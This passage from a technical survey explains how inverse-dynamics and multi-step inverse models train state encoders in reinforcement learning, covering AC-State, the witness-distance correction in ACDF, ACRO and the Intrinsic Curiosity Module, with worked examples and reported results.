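$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln q(A|Z,Z')] = H(A|Z,Z') + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how far the inverse model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the average loss is at least $H(A|Z,Z')$, and therefore

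$$I(A;Z'|Z) \ge H(A|Z) - \mathbb{E}[L_{\text{inv}}]$$

with equality when the inverse model is exact. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) uses an inverse model in a bound of this kind, and also uses it to steer the policy towards actions whose effects are easy to recognise.

If the behaviour policy chooses actions at random without regard to the state, $H(A|Z)$ is the same for every encoder, and each nat taken off the loss raises the bound by a nat. Otherwise the encoder has a second way to lower the loss, which is to record whatever the behaviour policy responds to. The total information about the action is

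$$I(A;Z,Z') = I(A;Z) + I(A;Z'|Z)$$

Training raises the sum, but only the second term measures what the action did.

Probes can show which term dominates. Shi and colleagues trained an encoder on Push-T with an inverse loss, a forward loss and SIGReg, then froze it and tried to predict the action from its latent states. The change from one state to the next gave an $R^2$ of 0.846, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. The better of the two states on its own gave 0.254, so most of the information about the action was in the change between them.

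### The corridor in numbers

Suppose the robot in the corridor has a fourth action, "turn", which reverses the direction it faces and leaves it on the same tile. The behaviour policy picks left, right, stay and turn with equal probability, and episodes never end, so the robot spends equal time on all five tiles. The lowest possible loss depends on what the encoder records.

| Encoder records | Lowest average loss (nats) |
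|---|---|
| Nothing (constant encoder) | 1.386 |
| Facing direction | 0.824 |
| Tile | 0.538 |
| Tile and facing direction | 0.139 |
| Tile, facing direction and lamp | 0.139 |

With a constant encoder, the inverse model can't tell which of the four equally likely actions was taken, so its loss is $\ln 4$. If the encoder records the tile and the facing direction, the model can identify the action with certainty on the three middle tiles, because each action there has a different result.

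On the leftmost tile, "left" runs the robot into the wall and has the same result as "stay". The inverse model's best prediction gives each action a probability of 1/2, so its loss is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ on every such transition. No encoder can remove this loss, because both actions produce the same images. Half the transitions from each end tile are ambiguous, and the robot spends two fifths of its time on the end tiles, so the average loss is $0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.693 = 0.139$.

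In the four-state example from the discussion of forward models, with the same behaviour policy, a constant encoder has an inverse loss of 1.018. Recording only the pair reduces this to 0.693, while recording only the member reduces it to 0.325. The inverse loss therefore favours the member, which policy-averaged forward prediction discarded entirely. Staying and switching are both common and equally likely, so telling them apart removes more uncertainty than telling common actions from rare ones. Only an encoder that separates all four states reaches zero loss.

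### Why an independent lamp doesn't help

The last two rows of the corridor table have the same loss because the lamp drops out of the best possible prediction. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, prove this with Bayes' rule, building on earlier work by Efroni and colleagues. Let $s$ be the controllable state (here the tile and facing direction) and $e$ everything that changes independently of the actions (here the lamp). If every image $o$ reveals both, and the behaviour policy $\pi$ ignores the lamp, then

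$$P(a|o,o') = \frac{P(o'|s',e')\,P(e'|e)\,P(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a|s)}{\sum_b P(o'|s',e')\,P(e'|e)\,P(s'|s,b)\,\pi(b|s)} = \frac{P(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a|s)}{\sum_b P(s'|s,b)\,\pi(b|s)}$$

The two factors that involve the lamp are the same for every action, so they cancel. Whether the lamp changes slowly or flickers therefore makes no difference to an inverse model, though it matters a great deal to a forward model.

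The loss therefore doesn't train the encoder to record the lamp, but the encoder may still do so because the loss doesn't penalise extra information. Lamb and colleagues note that an encoder that simply copies the image would also minimise the loss. Information about the lamp may be present before training, since even random encoders preserve much of what is in an image.

Removing information that is not needed to predict the action requires an additional constraint. Rakelly and colleagues added an information bottleneck, which penalises how much the features retain about the image, and tuned it so that the action-prediction loss did not rise. Shi and colleagues used no such bottleneck in their experiments, and the colours of the scene could still be decoded from the features.

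Ivashkov and colleagues found that their encoder left out a randomly moving dot that the agent could not control. However, they also trained it with a forward loss, and their explanation depends on both losses. Including the dot would make the next latent state harder to predict without making the action easier to identify.

### Where the signal runs out

The same problem arises whenever different actions produce the same visible change, as they do at the wall. A button press that has no visible effect until much later looks the same as doing nothing, so a one-step inverse loss gives the encoder no training signal about it.

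Velocity causes a related difficulty when the encoder receives one frame at a time. Suppose a cart moves 3 cm between two images. It may have been coasting at 3 cm per step, or it may have been moving at 2 cm per step before the motor pushed it. Both cases produce the same two positions, so the action cannot be inferred from them. Ivashkov and colleagues suggest the usual remedy, which is to give the encoder a short history of frames.

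The behaviour policy can also make the task too easy. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) points out that an inverse model, unlike a forward model, is not defined by the environment alone:

$$P(a|s,s') \propto P(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a|s)$$

The policy hardly matters on the middle tiles, because only one action fits each transition. But at the left wall, the answer depends entirely on the policy. If the policy chooses "left" three times as often as "stay", the correct probability of "left" is 75%.

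If the policy always moves right, the encoder has nothing to learn, because a constant encoder already predicts every action. If the policy moves right 97% of the time and takes each of the other three actions 1% of the time, a constant encoder has a loss of only 0.168 nats, so better features can reduce the loss by at most that much, compared with 1.386 nats under the uniform policy. A policy can also be predictable when its actions vary by state. If it always moves right from the left half of the corridor and left from the right half, an encoder that records only the half has zero loss.

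Random actions avoid this, but a random policy may reach only a small part of the environment. That may be why pretraining on random play failed for Shelhamer and colleagues on Pong.

Finally, the lamp cancels only if the behaviour policy ignores it. Suppose the robot is at the left wall, and a human operator drives it into the wall when the lamp is on and keeps it still when the lamp is off. The lamp then reveals the action, and an encoder that records the lamp's state can remove the $\ln 2$ that was irreducible before. Ivashkov and colleagues list distractors that correlate with the agent's actions but are outside its control as one limitation of their method.

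However, the encoder can miss information that correlates with the action. Rakelly and colleagues also trained an inverse model on data from an optimal policy in a game about catching falling fruit. The fruit's position influenced every move, but the features could fail to represent it, probably because the paddle's movement already showed which action the agent had taken.

### Distant states that look alike

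Even when actions are random and have visible effects, and there are no distractors, a perfect one-step inverse model can have an encoder that aliases states. Lamb and colleagues give an example with six states in a ring, $s_1$ to $s_6$, where action 1 moves the agent one state forward and action 0 moves it one state back. The encoder maps $s_1$ and $s_4$ to the latent state $i$, $s_2$ and $s_5$ to $j$, and $s_3$ and $s_6$ to $k$.

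| State | Latent state | After action 1 | Latent pair | After action 0 | Latent pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | $i$ | $s_2$ | $i \to j$ | $s_6$ | $i \to k$ |
| $s_2$ | $j$ | $s_3$ | $j \to k$ | $s_1$ | $j \to i$ |
| $s_3$ | $k$ | $s_4$ | $k \to i$ | $s_2$ | $k \to j$ |
| $s_4$ | $i$ | $s_5$ | $i \to j$ | $s_3$ | $i \to k$ |
| $s_5$ | $j$ | $s_6$ | $j \to k$ | $s_4$ | $j \to i$ |
| $s_6$ | $k$ | $s_1$ | $k \to i$ | $s_5$ | $k \to j$ |

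Each latent pair occurs with only one action. For example, the pair $i \to j$ always corresponds to action 1, whether the agent moved from $s_1$ to $s_2$ or from $s_4$ to $s_5$. The inverse model therefore has zero loss, even though the encoder maps opposite states on the ring to the same latent.

One-step prediction forces the encoder to separate the different outcomes of actions taken from the same state. The encoder cannot merge $s_1$ and $s_3$, because the two actions available at $s_2$ lead to them. But the objective never compares states three steps apart. For the same reason, an encoder for a long corridor can record only the tile number modulo 3 and still distinguish left, right and stay everywhere except near the end walls.

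This matters once the agent has a goal, as with the aliased pairs in the four-state example. To reach $s_1$ by the shortest route, the agent must move back from $s_2$ but forward from $s_5$, yet both states map to the latent state $j$.

Lamb and colleagues found the same error on a real robot arm that moved among a three-by-three grid of positions. They recorded six hours of random movement in front of a television, flashing lights and other distractors. The one-step inverse model merged the three positions in the middle row, as expected from the theory. A probe recovered the arm's position from its features with 86.75% accuracy, compared with 99.83% for a multi-step inverse model, which also predicts the first action of longer paths. Keeping the distractors reduced accuracy far more than merging the positions did, to 21.30% for a model that predicted the next image and 20.82% for an autoencoder.

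### Early results as an auxiliary loss

Shelhamer and colleagues were among the first to test inverse prediction as an extra loss for deep reinforcement learning, using six Atari games. They expected it to be easier than predicting observations, because there are far fewer actions than states. They also tried a dynamics task, in which they replaced one frame in a short sequence with a frame from another time and the network had to identify the replacement. The table shows how well the inverse model predicted actions during random play. It also gives the returns of agents pretrained on each task and then trained on reward, as percentages of the returns of an agent trained from scratch.

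| Game | Action accuracy | Chance | Return, inverse task | Return, dynamics task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 34.9% | 16.7% | 100% | 99% |
| Qbert | 17.5% | 16.7% | 97% | 105% |
| Seaquest | 25.5% | 5.6% | 101% | 101% |
| Space Invaders | 33.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 102% |
| BeamRider | 21.1% | 11.1% | 96% | 61% |
| Breakout | 33.9% | 16.7% | 102% | 37% |

Inverse pretraining was the safer choice because it never lowered the return by more than 4%, but it never raised it by more than 2% either. The accuracies suggest that the signal was weak. On Qbert, the model barely beat chance, so pretraining can have taught the encoder very little about the actions. On Pong, the final return matched the baseline, so the pretraining failure there was probably in learning speed. All these agents then trained the whole network on the same game's reward, so the results do not show how well the features would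 work for a new goal.

Lange, Krystiniak and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Efficiency with Auxiliary Tasks in Non-Visual Environments*, later compared auxiliary tasks on five control problems, from a pendulum to a simulated robot arm, using sensor readings such as joint angles instead of images. They used decoupled training, in which a separate network learns features from the auxiliary task alone and the agent takes those features as input. Predicting the next observation, or how it differs from the current one, generally worked better than predicting reward. The learned features clearly helped only in the more complex environments. On the arm task, one of the two reinforcement learning algorithms tested learned nothing from the raw readings but partly solved the task with features from forward prediction.

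Lange and colleagues left the inverse task out of the comparison because it did not work with their agents. Both algorithms were actor-critic methods, in which a critic estimates action values and the policy, or actor, follows the gradient of that estimate with respect to the action. In their design, the feature network for the inverse task takes the current and next observations as input, and the critic uses its output. The action then affects the critic's estimate through the next observation, which the environment produces, and backpropagation cannot pass through the environment. Also giving the critic the action directly does not solve the problem, because the gradient would still lack the part that runs through the environment.

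This problem comes from where the features enter the agent, so it doesn't show that inverse prediction produces poor features. An encoder that processes each observation separately avoids it, because the critic then needs only the current latent state. Rakelly and colleagues trained such an encoder with an inverse loss, froze it, and gave its features for the current image to a version of SAC, one of the two algorithms that Lange and colleagues used.

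## Multi-step inverse models and the recovery of the controllable state

A multi-step inverse model predicts the first action of a path from the path's two end states, so it compares states that a one-step model never has to distinguish. In some environments, this provably makes the encoder represent only the controllable state. A later method closes a gap in the original proof by using a longer horizon and a forward model.

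### A state that responds to actions, and noise that does not

The proofs assume an exogenous block Markov decision process, a model that Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*. The state of the world has two parts, the controllable state $s$ and the exogenous state $e$, or noise. Each follows its own rule:

$$P(s',e'|s,e,a) = P(s'|s,a)\,P(e'|e)$$

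The noise does not depend on the actions and never affects $s$. It may have any number of states and may be correlated over time. For an agent walking beside a pond, the noise could include the ducks, the ripples and the changing light.

"Block" means that two different pairs $(s,e)$ never produce the same observation. Each image therefore determines both $s$ and $e$, although its pixels aren't labelled as belonging to one or the other. The strictest version also assumes that the controllable state changes deterministically, so that $s' = T(s,a)$ for a fixed function $T$.

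In this model, the controllable state also has to include anything that affects what the actions do. A door that can block the robot is part of $s$ even if it opens on a timer that the robot can't affect. If the door opens at random, $s$ is no longer deterministic and the strict version doesn't apply.

### PPE: predicting the whole path

The algorithm that Efroni and colleagues proposed, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), needs every episode to start in nearly the same controllable state. It finds the controllable states that the agent can reach after one step, then after two, and so on, and stores one action sequence, or path, for each. At each stage, PPE does the following:

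1. It extends every stored path by every possible action.
2. It runs the extended paths many times in random order and records the final image of each run.
3. It trains a classifier to predict, from the final image, which path the agent followed.
4. If the classifier gives two paths nearly the same probability on every image, PPE concludes that they lead to the same controllable state and deletes one.

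The noise cannot help the classifier, because the agent commits to each path in advance and the noise evolves the same way under all of them. To succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$, PPE needs a number of episodes of the order of

$$S^2A^2H\ln\frac{|\mathcal F|\,SAH}{\delta}$$

where $S$ is the number of controllable states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the episode length and $|\mathcal F|$ the number of classifiers it can choose from. Neither the size of the image nor the number of noise states appears directly.

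Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a combination lock with ten actions, where one wrong action puts the main reward out of reach. The observations contained random bits that changed slowly. PPE solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, needed an added bonus for novelty to solve the two shortest and did not solve the others. A method based on a one-step inverse model solved none within 500,000 episodes.

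On a 7 × 7 grid world with coloured ellipses drifting across the image, PPE compared about 200,000 pairs of paths. With 200,000 episodes per time step, it no longer merged any paths that led to different states. Even with 500,000, it failed to merge 56 pairs that led to the same state, which wastes some exploration but loses no information.

### AC-State: predicting only the first action

PPE learns a separate encoder for each time step and relies on resets. Lamb and colleagues avoided both with AC-State, which trains a single encoder on one long recording. It draws a random time $t$ and a random gap $k$ between 1 and a horizon $K$, then encodes the observations at $t$ and $t+k$. A classifier $q$ receives the two latent states and $k$, and predicts the action taken at time $t$. The loss is

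$$L_{\text{multi}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,k}\left[-\ln q\big(a_t \mid \phi(o_t), \phi(o_{t+k}), k\big)\right]$$

Like the one-step loss, the multi-step loss does not penalise extra information. AC-State therefore chooses, from the encoders with the lowest loss, the one with the fewest distinct outputs. In practice, Lamb and colleagues approximated this rule with two bottlenecks. One penalises information about the image, and the other, vector quantisation, replaces each latent state with the nearest entry in a limited list of codes. Counting the transitions between codes then gives a graph that a standard shortest-path algorithm can use for planning.

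In the ring of six states, longer paths can help an inverse model distinguish opposite states that a one-step model could merge. Suppose the agent can also stay where it is. From $s_2$, it can reach $s_1$ in two steps by moving back once and staying once, in either order. It can reach $s_4$ in two steps only by moving forward twice. The first action is therefore "back" or "stay" for $s_1$ and "forward" for $s_4$. If the agent chooses actions uniformly, an encoder that merges $s_1$ and $s_4$ raises the average loss on these paths from 0.46 to 1.10 nats.

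### The proof and its assumptions

Lamb and colleagues assume that the controllable state evolves deterministically, has finitely many values, and can be moved from any value to any other in at most $D$ steps, where $D$ is the diameter. The last assumption excludes irreversible damage, such as a robot breaking its arm. The behaviour policy must not depend on the noise and must take every action in every controllable state. The proof also assumes unlimited data.

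The first half of the proof shows that an encoder outputting only $s$ can reach the lowest possible loss, because the noise cancels in Bayes' rule over $k$ steps just as it does over one.

The second half shows by induction on the path length that merging two controllable states raises the loss. The claim holds for one step because different outcomes from the same state require different actions. Suppose it holds for $h$ steps, and take two states that the agent can reach from the same start in $h+1$ steps. If both remain reachable after every possible first action, the $h$-step case implies that the encoder must separate them. Otherwise, some first action can still lead to one but not to the other. That action has positive probability given one end state and zero probability given the other, so the encoder must again separate them.

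The last step of the proof is that a horizon of $D$ separates all pairs of states, because the agent can reach every state from every other within $D$ steps. But the induction applies to states reachable in *exactly* the same number of steps, which is a stronger condition.

### Robot arm, mazes and a house

AC-State's encoder was nearly perfect on the robot arm with the television behind it. With 14,000 training images, the graph built from its codes gave transition probabilities with an error of 0.52%, compared with 16.6% for a one-step inverse model.

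In a harder test, the image showed nine mazes side by side, one with the controlled agent and eight with agents moving at random. A third of the actions sent the controlled agent back to its starting point, so a random policy had only a 1.7% chance of going ten steps without a reset. AC-State instead used its own graph to plan routes to rarely visited states. The first action of each route was random, and the loss used only these random actions so that the planner did not bias the training signal.

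After 25,000 steps, AC-State had visited all 68 controllable states, and its graph had no transition errors. Three encoders trained to reconstruct, contrast or predict images had reached 20 to 25 states, with errors above 90%. However, AC-State's encoder had slightly more outputs than the minimum, using 77 codes for the 68 states after 20,000 steps. When Lamb and colleagues limited it to 70 codes, the error rose to 4.4%.

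The third test used Matterport, a simulator built from photographs of real houses, with 20,000 steps of random movement between viewpoints. The camera's tilt changed at random as noise. AC-State predicted the viewpoint more accurately than three baselines and retained less information about the tilt. This evidence is weaker than that from the other two tests because the "action" the model predicted was the next viewpoint, so the training labels already identified the locations the encoder was supposed to discover.

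### Why a horizon equal to the diameter can be too short

*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) identified the gap in the proof. It defines the witness distance $W(u,v)$ as the smallest $k$ for which $u$ and $v$ can each be reached in exactly $k$ steps from some common state, called the witness. A multi-step inverse model is guaranteed to separate $u$ and $v$ only if its horizon is at least $W(u,v)$. From a witness at that distance, reaching $u$ and reaching $v$ require different first actions, because if the same first action could lead to both, the next state would be a witness one step closer, and $W(u,v)$ would not be the smallest distance.

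The witness distance can exceed the diameter $D$, as in the following graph with four states. In state $a$, action L leads to $b$ and action R leads to $d$. Both actions lead from $b$ to $c$, from $c$ to $a$, and from $d$ to $a$. The shortest route from $b$ to $d$ is $b \to c \to a \to d$, which takes three steps, and no other pair of states is farther apart, so $D = 3$. The table shows where the agent can be $k$ steps after leaving $a$.

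| Steps $k$ | First action L | First action R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $b$ | $d$ |
| 2 | $c$ | $a$ |
| 3 | $a$ | $b$ or $d$ |
| 4 | $b$ or $d$ | $a$ or $c$ |

States $c$ and $d$ first appear in the same row at $k=4$, so $W(c,d)=4$. With a horizon of 3, the classifier never has to tell them apart, because it is given $k$. An encoder with three outputs can therefore reach the lowest loss, and the fewest-outputs rule selects it over the correct encoder, which has four. Yet the agent can choose at $a$ whether to be at $c$ or $d$ four steps later.

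Levine and colleagues prove that the witness distance, if finite, is at most $2D^2 + D$. When the graph is aperiodic, the proof uses the loops through a state $u$, whose lengths have no common factor above 1. This is also true of some set of these loops in which the shortest has at most $D+1$ steps and the longest at most $2D+1$. By a theorem of Schur, the agent can combine the loops in this set into a round trip of any length from $D \times 2D = 2D^2$ upwards. To reach $v$, it can loop for $2D^2$ steps and then take the shortest path, which adds at most $D$. A round trip of the same total length returns it to $u$, so $u$ is itself a witness.

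A horizon of $2D^2 + D$ is therefore enough whenever all the witness distances are finite. For the four-state graph, the formula gives 21, although a horizon of 4 is enough. But no formula that grows more slowly than $D^2$ would always work, because there are graphs with arbitrarily large diameters on which AC-State fails at every horizon up to about $D^2/2$. Such long horizons could be a problem in practice. For a maze with a diameter of 20, the formula gives a horizon of 820, and after that many random moves the first action has almost no influence on where the agent ends up.

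### Periodic dynamics

In periodic environments, some witness distances are infinite. Suppose L leads from $a$ to $b$, then $c$, then back to $a$, while R leads from $a$ to $d$, then $e$, then back to $a$. As before, the actions matter only at $a$. Both loops take three steps, so paths from the same start to $b$ and to $c$ can never have the same length. The classifier needs only the identity of the loop the agent entered, so AC-State merges $b$ with $c$ and $d$ with $e$ at every horizon. A planner using these codes cannot determine whether the next step leads back to $a$.

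A single state in which the agent can stay put removes both problems. The agent can wait there until the two paths have equal lengths, so no witness distance exceeds $D$. The robot arm could stay still, which is one reason AC-State worked there with a short horizon. Levine and colleagues describe the failures as edge cases, but note that many real systems cannot stay in one state indefinitely.

### ACDF: adding a forward loss

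The method that Levine and colleagues propose, ACDF, makes two changes to AC-State. It extends the horizon to at least the largest finite witness distance, and it adds a latent forward model $g$ that predicts the next code:

$$L_{\text{ACDF}} = L_{\text{multi}} + \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln g\big(\phi(o_{t+1}) \mid \phi(o_t), a_t\big)\right]$$

The forward loss is zero only if each code and action always lead to the same next code. Merging $b$ with $c$ in the periodic example violates this condition, because $b$ leads to the merged code and $c$ leads to $a$. A constant encoder has zero forward loss, but the inverse loss rules it out.

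Both changes are necessary. In the four-state graph, $c$ and $d$ both lead to $a$ under either action, so merging them doesn't increase the forward loss, and only a longer horizon separates them.

Levine and colleagues prove that every encoder that minimises the combined loss correctly encodes the controllable state, and that the one with the fewest outputs is as small as possible. With a long enough horizon, the inverse loss separates all states at a finite witness distance. Any states that remain merged must then differ in phase, their position in the repeating cycle. If the merged codes still have deterministic dynamics, the phase advances independently of the actions, so it counts as noise.

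The original ring of six states, without the "stay" action, is a case of this. Every action moves the agent from an odd-numbered state to an even-numbered one or the reverse, so parity is noise and the smallest controllable state is the position modulo 3. AC-State and ACDF therefore merge opposite states at any horizon, which is correct by the definition. However, an agent using these codes cannot always find the shortest route to $s_1$. Recovering the controllable state does not guarantee that the features are sufficient for goals that also depend on the noise.

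The smallest controllable state may not be unique either. Suppose an environment has two tiles, a robot that can stay or move, and a lamp that switches on or off at every step. One valid encoder records the robot's tile. Another gives one output when the robot is on the left tile with the lamp on or the right tile with the lamp off, and a second output otherwise. Both encoders have two outputs and deterministic dynamics, but only the first is enough for the goal "be on the left tile".

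Levine and colleagues also considered two fixes that avoid a forward model. The first, predicting all the actions on the path, still merges states in some periodic environments. The second, duplicating frames to imitate a "stay" action, freezes the noise as well as the agent, so the noise appears controllable and can enter the learned representation.

### Tests of the correction

Levine and colleagues separated the losses from the difficulties of training neural networks by using environments with only ten observations and searching through every possible encoder. One of these environments had no noise and a diameter of 9, and its only correct encoder kept all ten states apart. The table shows how often each method found that encoder in 50 simulations of 16,000 steps.

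| Horizon $K$ | AC-State | ACDF |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0% | 0% |
| 13 | 0% | 96% |
| 14 | 0% | 100% |
| 17 | 10% | 100% |
| 22 | 98% | 100% |
| 30 | 30% | 100% |

Both methods fail at the horizon recommended in the original proof. The forward loss shortens the horizon needed and makes the method less sensitive to a horizon that is too long. AC-State's success rate falls beyond $K=22$, probably because it has to estimate more action probabilities from the same data.

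They then trained neural networks on images of nine mazes, counting a run as successful if plans made with the learned codes reached at least 98% of 1,000 random goals. The plans were open-loop, so the agent could not correct mistakes on the way. On the ordinary mazes, AC-State and ACDF both succeeded in all 20 runs. On mazes with a period of 10, AC-State succeeded in 1 run of 20, while ACDF succeeded in 19 and reached 97.5% of the goals in the remaining run.

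The best ACDF setting for the periodic mazes was $K=1$, although their largest finite witness distance was 10. With $K=5$ or $K=10$, no ACDF run had succeeded by the end of training. The successful method therefore combined a one-step inverse model with a forward model. The proof establishes which encoders minimise the loss given unlimited data, but not that a network will find one from 5,000 steps. To keep the forward loss stable, Levine and colleagues used a stop-gradient on the next code and let the forward loss update the encoder only at every fifth training step.

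### ACRO: continuous features from stored data

Multi-step prediction can also train an encoder with continuous outputs. Islam, Tomar and colleagues (2022) did this in *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information* with ACRO, which uses the same kind of loss without the bottleneck. They trained the encoder on recordings of simulated robots, froze it, then trained a policy on its features using the same recordings and their rewards.

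Their theoretical argument for removing noise concerns value learning. Many algorithms repeatedly replace an estimated value with the reward plus the best estimated value at the next state. Convergence proofs for these algorithms often require Bellman completeness, which means the features can represent the result of every such update. The exact controllable state has this property, but adding information to it can destroy it. Suppose the features record whether a lamp is on but not the timer that controls it. If an early value estimate happens to depend on the lamp, the updated estimate depends on the timer, which the features cannot represent.

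On 12 datasets without added distractors, policies using ACRO's features had an average return of 415.8, compared with 288.4 for one-step inverse features and 363.9 for an encoder trained with the value loss and image augmentation. ACRO also did best when a different video played behind the robot in each episode, and when the image showed nine robots but the actions controlled only one. Islam and colleagues did not compare ACRO with latent forward prediction methods such as SPR, arguing that these do poorly on control benchmarks.

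A separate comparison makes it less clear why ACRO works. It varied the action predictor's inputs and the policy that collected the data. "Mixed" data come from the training history of a partly trained agent.

| Input to the action predictor | Random data | Mixed data | Expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state and a state up to 15 steps later | 82.9 | 228.8 | 525.8 |
| The same, plus the number of steps $k$ | 43.1 | 251.8 | 302.2 |
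| Current and next state | 94.7 | 241.0 | 187.5 |
| Current state only | 0.5 | 229.4 | 496.8 |

Looking further ahead helped only with expert data. Islam and colleagues suggest that information persists over long periods only if the policy is good enough. But predicting the expert's action from the current state alone did about as well, given the large variation between runs, so much of the benefit may have come from learning what the expert responds to. A one-step model can miss that information, as in the fruit-catching game. A more distant image reveals less about the action, so the model has to rely on the current state.

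This matters for new goals because an expert's actions reflect the expert's task. All the policies in these tests learned the task that the data came from, so the results do not show whether the features would suit another task. Random data avoid this bias, but the longer horizon brought no gain on such data.

### What does not carry over to continuous control

Part of the theory still holds in continuous environments. Under the same conditions on the noise and the behaviour policy, the best action predictor doesn't need the noise, even if the controllable state has infinitely many values or changes at random. However, the encoder may still record the noise, and ACRO has no bottleneck to prevent this.

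The guarantee of recovering exactly the controllable state doesn't carry over to continuous states for either AC-State or ACDF. Choosing the encoder with the fewest outputs has no direct meaning when the outputs are continuous, and Lamb and colleagues state that their finite-state assumption rules out continuous control. The horizon $2D^2 + D$ is also no longer justified, because it depends on reaching exact states in a known number of steps. Random transitions are a problem even with finitely many states. If any first action might lead to either of two end states, no action reliably rules one out, so the argument for separating them fails.

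The Bellman completeness result also gives no guarantee for ACRO, because it applies to the exact controllable state. Islam and colleagues left it to future work to measure how closely ACRO's features match that state.

Other methods relax some of these assumptions one at a time. Levine and colleagues cite work by Mhammedi and colleagues with guarantees for linear controllable dynamics (2020) and for random transitions under time-dependent dynamics (2023). They also cite Wu and colleagues (2023), who extend AC-State to environments where the state can be recovered from a short history of observations but not from a single one.

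## Training both losses together and choosing their weights

A one-step inverse model can merge distant states, and a latent forward model can collapse. Training the encoder on both losses can prevent both failures, as it did in the periodic mazes, but it requires choosing how to weight the losses. A weight that works in one set-up may fail in another, partly because the encoder can change the size of the forward loss by rescaling its features.

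### A robot that pokes objects

Agrawal, Nair and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Poke by Poking*, trained the two models together on a real robot. It poked objects on a table at random for more than 400 hours, and recorded the camera image before and after each of over 100,000 pokes. The inverse model predicts the poke from the latent states of the two images, choosing among 400 locations, 36 angles and 11 lengths. The forward model predicts the second latent state from the first and the poke. The total loss is

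$$L = L_{\text{inv}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{fwd}}$$

where $L_{\text{inv}}$ adds up three cross-entropies, one each for location, angle and length, and $L_{\text{fwd}}$ is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual latent states. The inverse loss prevents collapse, while the forward loss acts as a regulariser, meaning an extra constraint that discourages the encoder from fitting accidents of the training data. It favours features that change predictably when the robot pokes something.

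To move an object to a new place, the robot gives the inverse model the current image and a goal image, carries out the predicted poke, takes a new image and repeats this up to ten times. The forward model is not used at this stage, so any advantage over an inverse model trained alone must come from the forward loss's effect on the features during training.

Agrawal and colleagues measured this advantage in a simulation where the agent pushed a red rectangle. With 10,000 or 20,000 training examples, the jointly trained model got closer to the goal in fewer steps than the inverse model alone. With 100,000 examples the two did equally well, so the forward loss only made up for a shortage of data.

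Agrawal and colleagues tested the real robot on goals much farther away than any single poke in the training data had moved an object. The joint model again did better than the inverse model alone, but no better than a simple baseline that located the object in both images and poked it towards the goal. The researchers point out that roughly correct pokes will eventually move an object to a distant goal, though by a zigzag route. The long-distance test is therefore fair evidence that the forward loss helped, but weak evidence that the features encoded much beyond the object's position. A separate test with nearby goals gives stronger evidence that they did. Both learned models turned objects to the desired angle more accurately than the baseline, which ignored the objects' shapes.

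### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) instead used the same pair of models to build the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which rewards an agent for exploring when the environment offers little or no reward.

The module's encoder turns four stacked greyscale frames of 42 × 42 pixels into 288 features, using four convolutional layers. The inverse model receives the features from before and after the action, passes them through a layer of 256 units and outputs a probability for each action. The forward model receives the earlier features and the action, and predicts the later features through a layer of the same size. Its error becomes the exploration reward:

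$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2$$

where $\eta$ is a scaling factor. The agent earns most where the forward model predicts badly, and the reward fades as the model improves. If the forward model predicted pixels, a lamp that flickered at random would earn the agent a reward forever. Predicting features trained with an inverse loss reduces this problem, because the lamp does not help to identify the action.

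The full objective combines the policy with the two prediction losses:

$$\min\left[-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] + (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{inv}} + \beta\,L_{\text{fwd}}\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the exploration reward plus any reward from the environment, $L_{\text{inv}}$ is the cross-entropy of the action, and $L_{\text{fwd}}$ is half the squared distance between the predicted and actual features. Pathak and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, so the inverse loss has four times the weight of the forward loss.

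The policy has a separate network with its own convolutional layers, so $\lambda$ has no direct effect on ICM's encoder, and the policy never takes ICM's features as input. The features influence the policy only through the reward, so success on new levels and maps is evidence that the policy transfers, not that the features do.

The features worked well as a source of exploration reward. In a 3D Doom maze where the only reward was at a goal 270 steps away, agents with ICM reached a perfect score, while the same learning algorithm without ICM scored zero. ICM still reached a perfect score when white noise covered 40% of the image. With the goal 350 steps away, 66% of the ICM runs succeeded, while a version that predicted pixels never did. That version also lacked the inverse model, so the comparison shows the value of the whole design but does not isolate the effect of either loss or test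 other values of $\beta$.

### Whether ICM's forward loss trains its encoder

If the forward model's error passes back into the encoder, $\beta$ controls how much the forward and inverse losses each shape the features. If a stop-gradient blocks that error, only the inverse loss shapes the features, and $\beta$ mostly affects how fast the models learn.

Ivashkov and colleagues describe ICM's encoder as receiving gradients only from the inverse loss. Pathak and colleagues do not mention a stop-gradient in the original ICM paper. They write that they optimise the two losses jointly, which suggests that both train the encoder. But they also write that the inverse model learns the feature space and the forward model makes predictions in it, which suggests that only the inverse loss trains the encoder.

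The formula also leaves unclear whether forward gradients reach the encoder. Read literally, it minimises the whole objective over all the parameters, including the encoder's, so they would. But the same reading would also train the encoder to make the forward error larger, because that error is part of the reward being maximised. Pathak and colleagues clearly did not intend this, since elsewhere they use the reward to train only the policy.

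Later implementations had to choose whether both losses train the encoder. The version in Ray, an open-source library, adds the two losses with weights $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, and one optimiser updates the encoder, the inverse model and the forward model. This fits the reading in which both losses train the encoder, but it is not evidence of what the original code did. Because implementations can differ in this choice, two agents described as "ICM with $\beta = 0.2$" may have encoders trained in different ways.

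### Why a weight does not carry over

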